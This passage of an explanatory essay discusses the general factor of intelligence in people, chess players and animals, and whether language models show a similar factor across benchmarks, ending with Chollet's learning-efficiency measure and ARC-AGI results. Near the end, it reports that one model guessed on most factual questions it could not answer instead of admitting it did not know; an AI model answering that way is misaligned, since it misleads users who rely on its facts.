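Later studies help explain why the correlation is low. Vaci, Edelsbrunner and Stern (2019), in *The joint influence of intelligence and practice on skill development*, followed chess players through their careers and found that intelligence and practice both raised their skill. With the same amount of practice, more intelligent players improved faster, reached a higher peak and declined less in old age, so it makes limited sense to divide the credit between intelligence and practice. Roland Grabner, one of the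 researchers, says in *Researchers investigate how important intelligence and practice are in chess* (Neuroscience News) that numerical intelligence helps most during a game and visual-spatial thinking hardly matters, which fits the pattern in the table.

Campitelli, Labollita and Bilalić (2025), in *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players*, argue that general tests share few mental processes with chess. They expected larger differences between chess players and other people on tasks that more closely resemble chess. In one task, people plan how to move balls between pegs. The 25 strong players solved 98% of the problems, and the 25 psychology students solved 72%. Another task uses questions whose obvious answer is wrong. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents,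 not 10. The players got 69% of these questions right and the students 25%. Both samples are small, and chess may have attracted people who already thought this way. Campitelli and colleagues also quote Burgoyne's result for fluid reasoning as 0.19 instead of 0.24, which would make the relation weaker.

Memory for chess positions is a better guide to playing strength. *The cognitive difference between amateur and expert chess players* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study of 51 Mexican university students who had been learning chess for six months to two years. They saw a position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it. They did better with positions from real games than with random arrangements, and their accuracy on the real positions explained 35% of the differences in their estimated ratings. Tests of planning and mental flexibility did not predict the ratings. Working memory was related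 to the ratings, but it did not significantly improve the prediction once the researchers accounted for memory for positions.

A person's chess rating is therefore weak evidence of how their general ability compares with other people's. Playing chess at all still shows that someone can follow rules and recognise objects, but nearly everyone can, so these abilities don't show up in the correlations between test scores.

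### What produces the correlations?

Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, a pattern in the scores, from psychological g, a single thing in the mind or brain that causes the pattern. Hardly anyone disputes the pattern. Spearman thought the cause was a kind of mental energy. Jensen suggested general properties of the brain, such as the speed or efficiency of its nerve cells. In Mike Anderson's theory, which Gignac and Szodorai summarise, verbal and spatial abilities come from unrelated modules, but both depend on one basic mechanism for processing information. If this mechanism is slow, all of a person's abilities suffer.

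Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, showed during the First World War that a common cause is unnecessary. Imagine that the mind contains 100 small elements, and that being well supplied with one has no bearing on how good the others are. Each test draws on 50 of them at random, and a person's score is the sum of the 50. Any two tests will share about 25 elements. If each element has a variance of 1, then:

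- the variance of each test is 50;
- the covariance of two tests, which comes only from the elements they share, is about 25;
- the correlation is 25/50, or 0.5.

Three such tests would have the same correlations as the tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and rotation above. Their first component would account for two thirds of the variance, even though nothing in the model resembles general intelligence and only 12 or 13 of the 100 elements would contribute to all three tests.

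In Thomson's model, if one test draws on a proportion p of the elements and another on a proportion q, their expected correlation is √p × √q. A single factor with loadings of √p and √q would produce exactly the same correlation. Spearman checked for a general factor by looking for this pattern of products, so Thomson's model would pass his check.

Shalizi ran a more elaborate version on a computer, with 1,000 imaginary people, 11 tests and 2,766 independent abilities. A single factor described 48% of the variance, and a standard statistical test showed no sign that a second one was needed. Across a thousand repetitions with new random choices, the average was 29%. He does not offer this as a realistic model of the mind, and its general factor is too tidy to be one, because real intelligence tests fail the same statistical check.

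The economist Noah Smith (2013), in *Nuthin' but a 'g' thang*, needs only two independent abilities. Suppose that people can solve most problems by picturing them, by manipulating symbols, or by some mixture of the two. If X and Y are a person's levels of these abilities, the score on test m is bₘX + cₘY plus luck, where the weights bₘ and cₘ are positive. The covariance of tests m and n is then

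bₘbₙ × variance of X + cₘcₙ × variance of Y

which is always positive. Researchers could tell the two abilities apart if they had several tests that used only one of them, but such tests would be hard to find if most problems can be solved either way.

Mutualism and process overlap theory also explain the general factor without a single cause. Process overlap theory resembles Thomson's model but gives a larger role to the processes that control attention.

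Evidence from training fits some of these theories better than others. Gignac and Szodorai describe two students who practised repeating strings of digits. A typical adult can repeat about seven. After about 250 hours of practice, one student could repeat 68 and the other 82. The first reached 106 after another 350 hours. Yet such training often fails to improve memory even for letters. This counts against a simple version of mutualism, in which a large gain in one ability should help the others, although the theory is mainly about growth in childhood. It counts less against a common cause, because someone can learn a trick for digits without changing the speed of their brain.

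The choice between these explanations matters to anyone who hopes to give a machine something like human g. If one property of the brain causes the correlations, an engineer might find a counterpart for machines and improve many abilities at once. If Thomson's account is right, there would be no such property to copy, and the engineer would have to build a large number of parts.

### Is the factor an artefact of the tests?

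Shalizi calls g a myth in his title because, he argues, finding a general factor adds nothing to finding positive correlations. He relies on the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which implies that whenever all the correlations in a table are positive, one component has more variance than any other, and every test contributes to it positively. The theorem does not guarantee that this component is large, so Shalizi estimated its typical size by filling tables for five imaginary tests with random positive correlations. A single factor described 47% of the variance on average.

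He gives cars as an example. Price, engine size, weight and length tend to rise together across models, so a factor analysis of cars produces a general factor that is roughly "bigness". This factor is a useful summary, but no hidden quantity of bigness makes a car both long and expensive.

Shalizi also claims that mental tests correlate because psychologists design them to. A new test gains acceptance by agreeing with the old ones, so tests that disagree never enter the battery. Dalliard replies that many psychologists have tried to avoid a general factor and failed. The designers of the 29-test battery that Carroll analysed regarded g as a statistical artefact, yet all their tests correlated positively. Louis Thurstone claimed in 1938 to have measured seven independent abilities, but Spearman and Hans Eysenck later found a general factor in his data. J. P. Guilford reported in 1964 that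 up to a quarter of the correlations between his tests were indistinguishable from zero. But his subjects were mostly university students, who differ less from one another than the general public does. When a later researcher corrected for this and similar problems, all the correlations were positive.

Jean Piaget's tasks are a good test of Shalizi's claim because Piaget devised them to study how children's thinking develops rather than to rank children. In one task, a child has to say whether the amount of water changes when someone pours it into a taller glass. Lloyd Humphreys and colleagues gave 27 Piagetian tasks to 150 children in 1985 and found a strong general factor, which was closely related to the children's IQ scores. As Dalliard acknowledges, the sample included an unusually large number of children with mild intellectual disabilities, which would have raised the correlations.

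As Smith warns his readers, much of Dalliard's blog argues that black people are less intelligent than white people. But the studies in this reply are other people's published work, and they are strong evidence that the positive manifold is a fact about people and not just a product of how psychologists choose tests.

Positive correlations between tests do not show what causes the general factor. Dalliard thinks a result from the Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart does. Twins and their relatives took 42 tests from three batteries. All 861 correlations between the tests were positive, and the general factors of the three batteries were statistically indistinguishable. Dalliard argues that if the general factor merely reflected the particular abilities a battery sampled, different batteries would give different factors.

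That conclusion does not follow from Thomson's model. Suppose that two batteries have 20 tests each and every test draws at random on half of the same elements. The total scores on the two batteries would correlate at

(20 × 0.5) / (1 + 19 × 0.5) = 0.95

because 20 tests between them cover nearly everything. The general factors would agree even more closely than the totals. The Minnesota result does count against versions of the theory in which each battery covers a different part of the mind.

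Dalliard also says that Shalizi ignores evidence from genetics and brain research, but Shalizi had discussed heritability. Height is strongly heritable and blood fat levels are moderately heritable, so their sum is also heritable, even though it is meaningless. The abilities in Thomson's model could each be heritable too, which would make its general factor heritable without making it a single cause. This answers the simple argument that g must be one real thing because it runs in families. But g is still useful for prediction, because a score can help forecast exam results or job performance whatever produces the score.

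### Gardner's multiple intelligences

In *Frames of Mind* (1983), the Harvard psychologist Howard Gardner proposed that people have seven separate intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, musical, spatial, bodily-kinesthetic, interpersonal (understanding others) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He later added an eighth, for recognising plants, animals and other things in nature. The bodily kind includes skill in handling objects, so in Gardner's view clearing a table would exercise a form of intelligence.

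Gardner drew partly on brain injuries that destroy one ability and spare the rest. These injuries show that the abilities depend on different parts of the brain, but the abilities can still be correlated across healthy people. Similarly, a person can lose one leg and keep the other, even though people with a long left leg nearly always have a long right one.

Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon tested Gardner's theory of eight intelligences in 2006 by giving 200 adults two tests for each one. The tests of language, logic, space, nature and understanding other people all had substantial loadings on one general factor, while those of music, movement and self-knowledge had weaker loadings. Gardner objected that the tests relied too much on language and logic, which would make different intelligences look more alike than they are. That could be true of some of the tests, but he has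 not produced a battery in which the eight intelligences are independent. Robert Sternberg did build tests to separate analytic, creative and practical intelligence, but scores on the three were highly correlated, which he attributed to the shared method of testing.

Gardner's argument is stronger for physical and musical skills, which are less closely related to g. Dalliard dismisses bodily intelligence as a redefinition of the word "intelligence", because athletes and dancers have skills "with little intellectual content". But if psychologists exclude such skills from the start, the finding that all mental abilities correlate depends partly on which abilities they call mental. It is difficult to program a robot to fold a towel, which suggests that physical skills require more information processing than Dalliard's phrase implies.

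### General factors in other animals

If people's scores correlate because of some basic property of brains, similar correlations might appear in other species. Krakauer cites the best-known evidence, an experiment by Louis Matzel and colleagues in 2003. They gave 56 mice five learning tasks, including finding a way through a maze, picking out a smell and learning to avoid a place. Mice that learned one task quickly tended to learn the others quickly, and one factor accounted for 38% of the variance. If all pairs of tasks were equally correlated, that would correspond to correlations of about 0.22, roughly half the human average.

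With so few animals, the figure is imprecise. Even if the five tasks were completely unrelated, chance correlations in a sample this size would typically raise the first component's share of the variance from 20% to nearly 30%. A calm mouse might also do better than a frightened one on every task without being a better learner. Matzel's team tried to limit this problem by using tasks with different motives, such as hunger and escape. Thomson's argument also applies to mice, so even a clear general factor would not show that they have a single general ability.

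Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed the animal evidence in 2017 and judged that it supported general intelligence in at least some species, including rodents and primates. Many of the researchers who published responses disagreed, some because they thought the evidence too thin and others because positive correlations can arise without a general ability.

"General factor" has two meanings here. Matzel's factor describes differences among mice, as g describes differences among people. Other researchers treat each species as if it were one test-taker. Simon Reader and colleagues, for example, collected published reports of tool use, deception, social learning and other behaviour in 62 primate species, and found in 2011 that species with many reports of one kind tended to have many of the others. This second kind of factor ranks species, so it is closer than human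 g to the idea of a ladder. But it can rank only species that researchers can score on the same behaviour, and counting tools would be a poor way to compare a chimpanzee with a dolphin, which has no hands.

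## Do AI systems have a general factor of their own?

The general factor in human test scores describes differences between people, so it can't show how machines' abilities are related. But researchers can study machines the same way, with AI models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. Several teams have done this with language models since 2023, and all found that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. The general factor is usually larger than it is in people. Its meaning is less clear, partly because none of these studies included a chess engine or a household robot.

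### Language models as test-takers

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), Ilić and Gignac analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. They took the scores from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many models there are modified copies of others, so the researchers removed near-duplicates, which cut the sample from 3,862 to 591. The tests covered subjects such as mathematics, history, health and law. In one test, the models had to give the most plausible continuation of everyday scenes, such as a woman trying to bath a dog.

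All the correlations between tests were positive, averaging 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. One general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac had expected four narrower factors beneath it, for reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge, but this structure did not fit the data. They found only one narrower factor, which combined reading and knowledge.

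Part of the difference from people comes from the tests. A language model does not get tired, so it can take tests with thousands of questions, and long tests have less random error to weaken their correlations. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests were also more alike than those in a good human battery, since all used written language and none tested spatial ability. But even the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60.

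Ilić and Gignac call the factor "artificial general ability" because they are not sure it is intelligence. It might be achievement, meaning what a system has already learned. Intelligence tests are supposed to pose new problems, and language models are trained on so much text that it is hard to know which problems are new to them. Gignac and Szodorai argued earlier that the evidence for achievement may be stronger.

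They had also proposed using "artificial general intelligence" to mean positive correlations among the scores of AI systems, rather than a human level of ability. This would be confusing. Four systems that scored 1, 2, 3 and 4 out of 100 on every test would have a perfect general factor, although all would be nearly useless. There might be no general factor among four systems that scored between 98 and 100 on everything, because the small differences between them could be random.

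Later studies used other models and tests. Krakauer collected results for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, although fewer than half of the possible scores were available. Among the 19 models with scores on all five main benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance among 156 models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported a figure of only about half in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. It used a wider range of benchmarks, which included understanding videos, operating a computer and playing the factory-building game Factorio.

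| Analysis | Models | Tests | General factor's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About 50% |

The share is smaller where there are more tests and they are more varied, which would make sense if a short list of benchmarks mostly tests similar things. The comparison is rough, because the models and statistical methods also differ. Subject matter alone seems to make little difference. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories.

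### Later models and larger models

Almost any two benchmarks will correlate if a sample mixes old and new models, because developers improve nearly everything from one year to the next. Suppose half the models in a sample come from 2023 and average 30 on each of two benchmarks, while the other half come from 2025 and average 80. Even if scores on the two benchmarks are unrelated within each year, with a standard deviation of 5, they will correlate at 0.96 across the whole sample. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary correlate among schoolchildren because both increase with age.

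Epoch AI warns that this effect raises some of its own correlations. To measure the effect, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and calculated how far each model was above or below it. Release dates accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. With the trend removed, all the correlations were still positive, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. A straight line removes too little of the trend if progress speeds up or slows down, so the true share may be somewhat lower than 77%. But Krakauer also found a strong general factor among seven models from a single six-month period, which left little time for a trend.

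Model size is another possible explanation. A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a larger network can capture more complicated patterns. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the number of parameters correlated with the general factor at 0.54. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor is mostly a stand-in for model size. Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks, such as detecting sarcasm, working out dates and keeping track of objects as people swap them. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. Kearns then predicted each model's scores from its number of parameters and correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The average correlation fell to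 0.48, and the first component's share of the variance fell from about 62% to 49%. Size explains part of the factor, but what remains is about as strong as the positive manifold in people.

Kearns goes further and calls the general factor illusory. An ordinary factor analysis of the 19 tasks gave one dominant factor, with 72% of the variance that the factors explained. In Kearns's preferred analysis, which takes size into account, the three largest factors had shares of 41%, 36% and 14%. But this analysis also rescaled the scores so that an improvement from 90% to 95% counted for more than one from 50% to 55%. Rescaling the scores without taking size into account gave almost the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%), so it was the rescaling that broke up the dominant factor. If Kearns's three factors are correlated, as broad abilities in people are, they could still have a general factor above them.

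The effects of shared training data and design are harder to assess. Nearly all language models are transformers trained on overlapping collections of internet text. Features that all models share cannot explain why some score higher than others, but they can explain why an improvement in one ability comes with improvements in others. If a developer finds better text, the model may get better at history and law together because the text covers both. Benchmark questions also sometimes leak into the training text, and a model that had seen the answers to many benchmarks would score higher on all of them without being more capable. To separate these causes, researchers would need models that differed only in their training data, but the developers of most models do not publish enough about them.

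### Is the factor getting weaker?

Krakauer argues that the general factor rose and then fell. It was strongest, in his account, while developers were all building larger versions of the same kind of model, and weakened when they began to specialise. His evidence is the first component's share on four benchmarks:

| Release period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
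| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last group includes early reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering. Krakauer suggests that a second factor had appeared by then, separating models that search deeply for an answer from models that recall a great deal.

Four models are too few to show this. With so small a sample, chance correlations are large enough that even four unrelated benchmarks would typically give a first component with about 60% of the variance. Krakauer calls the second factor suggestive. His permutation tests, which shuffle the scores to show what chance alone would produce, did not confirm a second factor in any group large enough to test.

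The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, is based on 15 models. Specialisation could explain it, but so could the benchmarks becoming too easy. Between those two periods, the average score on Krakauer's five main benchmarks rose from 59% to 80%. As models approach full marks, their scores differ less, and random errors account for more of the remaining differences.

Krakauer looks for further signs of specialisation by subtracting the general factor from each model's scores and correlating what is left. Across the five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations are then negative, and the average of all ten is −0.24. He concludes that models gain some abilities at the expense of others, but the subtraction alone would produce almost the same average. The general factor is close to a plain average of the five scores, so subtracting it leaves each model with positive and negative remainders that add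 up to about zero. If five equally variable quantities always add up to zero, the average correlation between them is exactly −1/4.

The pairs that stay positive might show which abilities belong together, but the samples are too small to settle this. Competition mathematics correlates with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic correlates with programming (0.53). But when Krakauer analysed two groups of seven models separately, the correlation between mathematics and science was 0.92 in the earlier group and 0.13 in the later one.

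He also questions whether researchers should test models without tools, since models now routinely search the web and run programs. He compares this to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write. But if researchers allow tools, the score measures the model and its tools together, as when a language model copies Stockfish's moves.

### One ability or many separate investments?

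A general factor might exist because models have one underlying ability, or because developers work on many abilities at once. Epoch AI calls these possibilities the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. In the deep world, developers can only improve the underlying ability, which raises every score. In the contingent world, improving a model's coding doesn't improve its mathematics, but developers pay to improve both because customers want both. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

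AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models, by contrast, learned only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, yet overtook specialised programs at many language tasks.

Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent world in its own data. Models scored high on the second-largest component, after the general one, if they were good at operating computers but relatively weak at visual tasks and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding and on models that carry out tasks by themselves, which had not made Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics. The component was only borderline significant, and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the result does not show what current versions of Claude are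 good at.

Epoch AI considers developers' heavy spending on practice material for particular industries stronger evidence, though such training might also improve other abilities. It suggests testing models on something unusual that developers have not prepared them for. If one underlying ability drives the scores, the results should still follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual.

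Haznitrama and colleagues come close to such a test. They gave ten models adapted versions of three tasks psychologists use to test people. In one task, the model sees a grid of patterns with a gap and picks the pattern that belongs there. Scores on the image version of this task correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks, but with ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.57 to 0.68. The average across all three tasks correlated with the standard benchmarks at 0.86, so most of what the tasks measured followed the general factor.

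The same experiment shows that a general factor in models need not reflect the same strengths and weaknesses as in people. People solved about 81% of the image puzzles but only 43% of a version made of letters and symbols, while models generally did better with text. In another task, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid reopening boxes that cannot contain one. People did almost perfectly when they could see a record of their earlier moves, so their main difficulty was remembering those moves. The models always had this record, but GPT-5 still scored only 0.63 out of 1 when the boxes appeared as an image, compared with 0.99 when a written description accompanied the image.

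Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both now several generations old, tended to do worse on the same versions of the tasks that people found harder. The other eight models either showed no such tendency or tended to do worse on the versions people found easier. If a single ability does explain the models' scores, it may be quite different from whatever explains human g.

### One index for every model

Strong correlations make it tempting to give each model one overall score. A plain average would not work well, because models from different years rarely take the same tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, solves this problem by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. If C is a model's capability and D is a benchmark's difficulty, a simple version of the formula is:

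expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(D − C))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The full version also gives each benchmark its own slope, because some benchmarks separate models more sharply than others.

Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark and a newer model scores 88%. The formula places the newer model 2 points higher. On a harder benchmark, the newer model scores 50% and the latest model scores 88%, so the latest model is another 2 points higher. That puts it 4 points above the old model, even though the two have no test in common. The formula also predicts that the latest model would score 98% on the easy benchmark.

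Epoch AI uses this approach in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks, and reports that the index predicts models' scores very well. Epoch AI also publishes curves that convert an index value into an expected score on each benchmark.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that capability has risen in a straight line over time, although the calculation doesn't use dates. The line is straight because of the formula, in which each extra point of capability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7. A graph of those odds would show exponential growth in the same data. The index ranks models consistently, but the choice of formula determines which gaps between them count as equal.

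The formula gives each model a single capability, C, so it cannot represent a model that is strong at one kind of task and weak at another. If someone added Stockfish, with full marks for chess and zero for everything else, the calculation would still produce a value for C. But no value could predict both results unless chess were the easiest benchmark on the list.

An overall ranking can also hide important differences between leading models. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis, the firm behind the simulated humanoid test, ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second in its index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In the firm's test of factual knowledge, Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, instead of admitting it did not know. In October the firm had measured rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

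Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. With Astra's rate of guessing, a model would give about 24 wrong answers and answer "I don't know" 16 times. With Carbon's rate, it would give about 4 wrong answers and answer "I don't know" 36 times. The two tie if only correct answers count. If each wrong answer subtracts a mark, they score 36 and 56. For someone who wants facts for a newspaper article, this difference should matter far more than a place or two in the overall ranking.

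### Which systems belong in the sample?

All these analyses cover language models, and leaving out other machines has a large effect. Suppose that four general-purpose systems and two specialists take tests in chess and laundry, with these invented marks:

| System | Chess | Laundry |
|---|---|---|
| General system A | 10 | 10 |
| General system B | 20 | 20 |
| General system C | 30 | 30 |
| General system D | 40 | 40 |
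| Chess engine | 100 | 0 |
| Laundry robot | 0 | 100 |

Among the four general systems, chess and laundry scores have a correlation of 1, and a single factor accounts for all the variance. Adding the chess engine lowers the correlation to about −0.45, and adding the laundry robot as well lowers it to about −0.58. The positive manifold disappears even though the four general systems have not changed.

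In the full sample, the first component still accounts for 79% of the variance, but chess and laundry now have opposite signs, so it separates chess specialists from laundry specialists rather than capable systems from incapable ones. A large first component is therefore evidence of a general factor only when every test contributes to it positively.

The proportion of specialists matters too. With 100 general-purpose systems spread evenly over the same four marks, adding the two specialists would leave a correlation of about 0.47, which is typical of tests taken by people.

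Researchers can settle such questions about people by sampling from a population, such as all the adults in a country. Machines have no obvious equivalent. One could count each design, each released version or each copy in use, and a popular chess program would carry a different weight each time. Kearns doubts that even language models form a proper population, because developers may release only the models that do well in their own tests, and because the mix of models changes quickly.

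In a 2023 disagreement largely about this question, Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, argued that intelligence is best understood as one broad ability, especially in discussions of AI. His evidence included the correlation of 0.72 between the mathematical and verbal parts of the SAT, an American university entrance exam. He allowed that tutoring or a healthy childhood diet might explain some of it, but said people still need a word for whatever makes someone good at both. For machines, he appealed to the "bitter lesson", the AI researcher Richard Sutton's observation that methods that use more computing power have tended to beat methods that build in human knowledge. If more computing power and data improve many abilities together, it makes sense to speak of a system as more or less intelligent overall.

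A critic on the forum LessWrong replied that the two parts of the SAT are very similar, since both consist of written questions. The critic also argued that human abilities correlate largely because people share a basic design, with the same main parts. Most people can see, remember last week, use language and control their hands, while AI systems may lack any of these abilities. GPT-4 might do brilliantly in a written exam on football but could not play, and a trained monkey might kick a ball but would fail the exam. The critic accepted that "intelligence" is a useful word for comparing GPT-2 with GPT-4, which are similar in design, but saw no good way to say whether a language model is smarter than a self-driving car.

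In the example with six systems, Alexander's view fits the four general-purpose ones, while the critic's fits the whole group. One reader of the exchange suggested that computing power might be the equivalent of g for machines. That may be true among language models, but computing power could not rank every machine, because Stockfish plays superhuman chess on just a laptop.

Some of the critic's examples are now out of date. Language models can process images, and GPT-6 Astra has controlled a robot arm. As single models take on work that once needed separate machines, researchers will be able to give more systems the same varied tests and check whether those that are better at mathematics also tend to be better at handling cloth.

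## Is general intelligence an ability to learn instead of a score?

Many AI researchers use "general intelligence" to mean the ability to learn to do new things, whereas benchmark scores measure what a system can already do. On this definition, Stockfish's failure at housework is expected, because its developers gave it skill at chess and no means of learning anything else. A ten-year-old who loses to Stockfish can still learn a new task, such as folding towels, in an afternoon.

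AlphaZero complicates the idea that general intelligence is an ability to learn, because it did learn. The network that DeepMind trained on chess could play only chess, but the same method also trained networks that mastered Go and shogi, and in 2022 DeepMind adapted it to find faster ways of multiplying matrices. Whether AlphaZero can learn something new depends on whether the name means the trained network or the training method. Even the method could not learn to fold towels, because it needs a perfect simulation to practise in.

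### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky argues that we should explain the difference between humans and chimpanzees, not the differences among humans. A human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, and the two species share most of their DNA. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a person can look at both and imagine an enormous dam with a honeycomb inside. People have also learned to do things they have no instinct for, such as landing probes on Mars. Yudkowsky uses "general intelligence" to mean whatever makes this possible, and leaves open how many separate improvements in the brain it consists of.

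He sets g aside for the same reason. Someone trying to build the first flying machine should ask how birds fly at all, and would gain little from a "Fly-Q" that showed which pigeons fly slightly better than others.

In 2016 the narrow system AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by choosing among legal moves. The result of a game also depends on how well the opponent has slept, so a machine that could learn about people, sleep and telephones might work out that a prank call the night before would help it win. AlphaGo could not find such a plan because it planned only within Go and had no way to learn about anything else.

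One ability can serve many tasks if tasks that look different require some of the same work from the brain. Yudkowsky imagines an ancient Greek who sees nothing in common between captaining a ship, forging iron and fighting with a spear. Someone who knew a little about the brain might notice that all three need plans built from smaller plans, and constant corrections to movements. Yudkowsky thinks people underestimate such overlaps because they can see how a ship differs from an anvil but can't see the shared work. He expects scientists to find more overlap as they learn more about brains, so he thinks we should already assume there is more than we can see.

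The history of chess is a reason to doubt that last step. Newell, Shaw and Simon assumed that chess relied on the same underlying processes as other thinking, but later research showed that a program could play chess with almost none of them. Yudkowsky accepts that superhuman Go did not require general intelligence either. He places the serious disagreements between two extremes, which are driving a red car instead of a blue one, which takes the same abilities, and playing noughts and crosses, which needs only a trivial program. Only experiments can show where housework lies between them.

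Another weakness of comparing species is that only one has landed probes or proved theorems. Any difference between humans and chimpanzees, including our habit of learning from one another, could therefore help explain those achievements. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children. The children did much better at learning from other people and communicating with them, but about as well as the chimpanzees at tasks involving space, quantity and cause. Some of our advantage may come from our ability to learn what others have already worked out.

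General intelligence in Yudkowsky's sense comes in degrees, and a machine could have it without performing at a human level. It might be able to learn almost any subject but learn each one less well than we do, partly because it lacked our evolved abilities to run, throw stones and outwit one another.

### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet turned the ability to learn into a formula. He observes that developers can "buy" skill by building knowledge into a program, as IBM did with Deep Blue, or by training it on huge amounts of data. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 beat top players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, non-champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

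The skill of a hand-coded chess program comes from its programmers. Chollet considers such a program no more intelligent than the ink and paper used to write down a proof.

He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. For any task, let the "solution" be the shortest program that performs it well enough. His formula then uses four quantities:

- Skill is how well the system performs after training.
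- Priors are the share of the solution that the system contained before training.
- Experience is the new and relevant information that the system received during training, compared with the length of the solution. Information that the system fails to absorb counts again when it comes round a second time.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution still missing from the original system and the simplest program that copes with the training examples. It measures how far the real task lies from what the system has practised.

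Leaving out some averaging over possible courses of training, a task contributes

value of the task × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen set of tasks. Suppose that three robots end up folding towels equally well. The figures are invented.

| Robot | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Difficulty / (priors + experience) |
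|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| Ready-made folder | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The slow-learning robot has to see everything twice. The robot that came already programmed to fold towels scores zero because it learned nothing, although it folds them just as neatly. Stockfish would score zero at chess for the same reason.

Someone still has to choose the tasks in the formula and how much weight to give each, a choice Chollet calls subjective. He rejects Legg and Hutter's aim of a single absolute scale and recommends using tasks that people can learn, because those are the only ones we can currently assess meaningfully. He also holds that two systems can be compared only on tasks both can learn, and only at a level of skill both can reach. A language model that could not learn to fold laundry and a laundry robot that could not learn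 to translate could not be ranked together. Chollet's measure therefore does not place all minds on a single scale, and he does not present it as the one true definition of intelligence. A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, doubts that our broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to learning efficiently, but accepts that learning efficiently is one sign of it.

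### The ARC-AGI tests

No program can find the shortest solution to every task, so Chollet designed a practical test. Each puzzle in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles use no words and assume only the knowledge that Chollet thinks people are born with, such as knowing that objects don't vanish. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising answers doesn't help.

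*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes the third version, a collection of small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, has a few controls and receives no instructions, so they have to discover even the aim of the game. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished.

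To score a system on each level, the foundation divides the number of moves a fairly good human player makes by the number the system makes, then squares the result. A system that takes twice as many moves as the human gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more.

These choices can change the ranking. Suppose system A takes as many moves as people in one game and makes no progress in another, while system B takes 1.5 times as many moves as people in both games. A scores 50% overall and B scores 44%. Without the squaring, B would lead by 67% to 50%.

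When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in July, 30% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 later that month, over 99% for GPT-6 in September and 100% for GPT-6.2 in November. GPT-6.2 also scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

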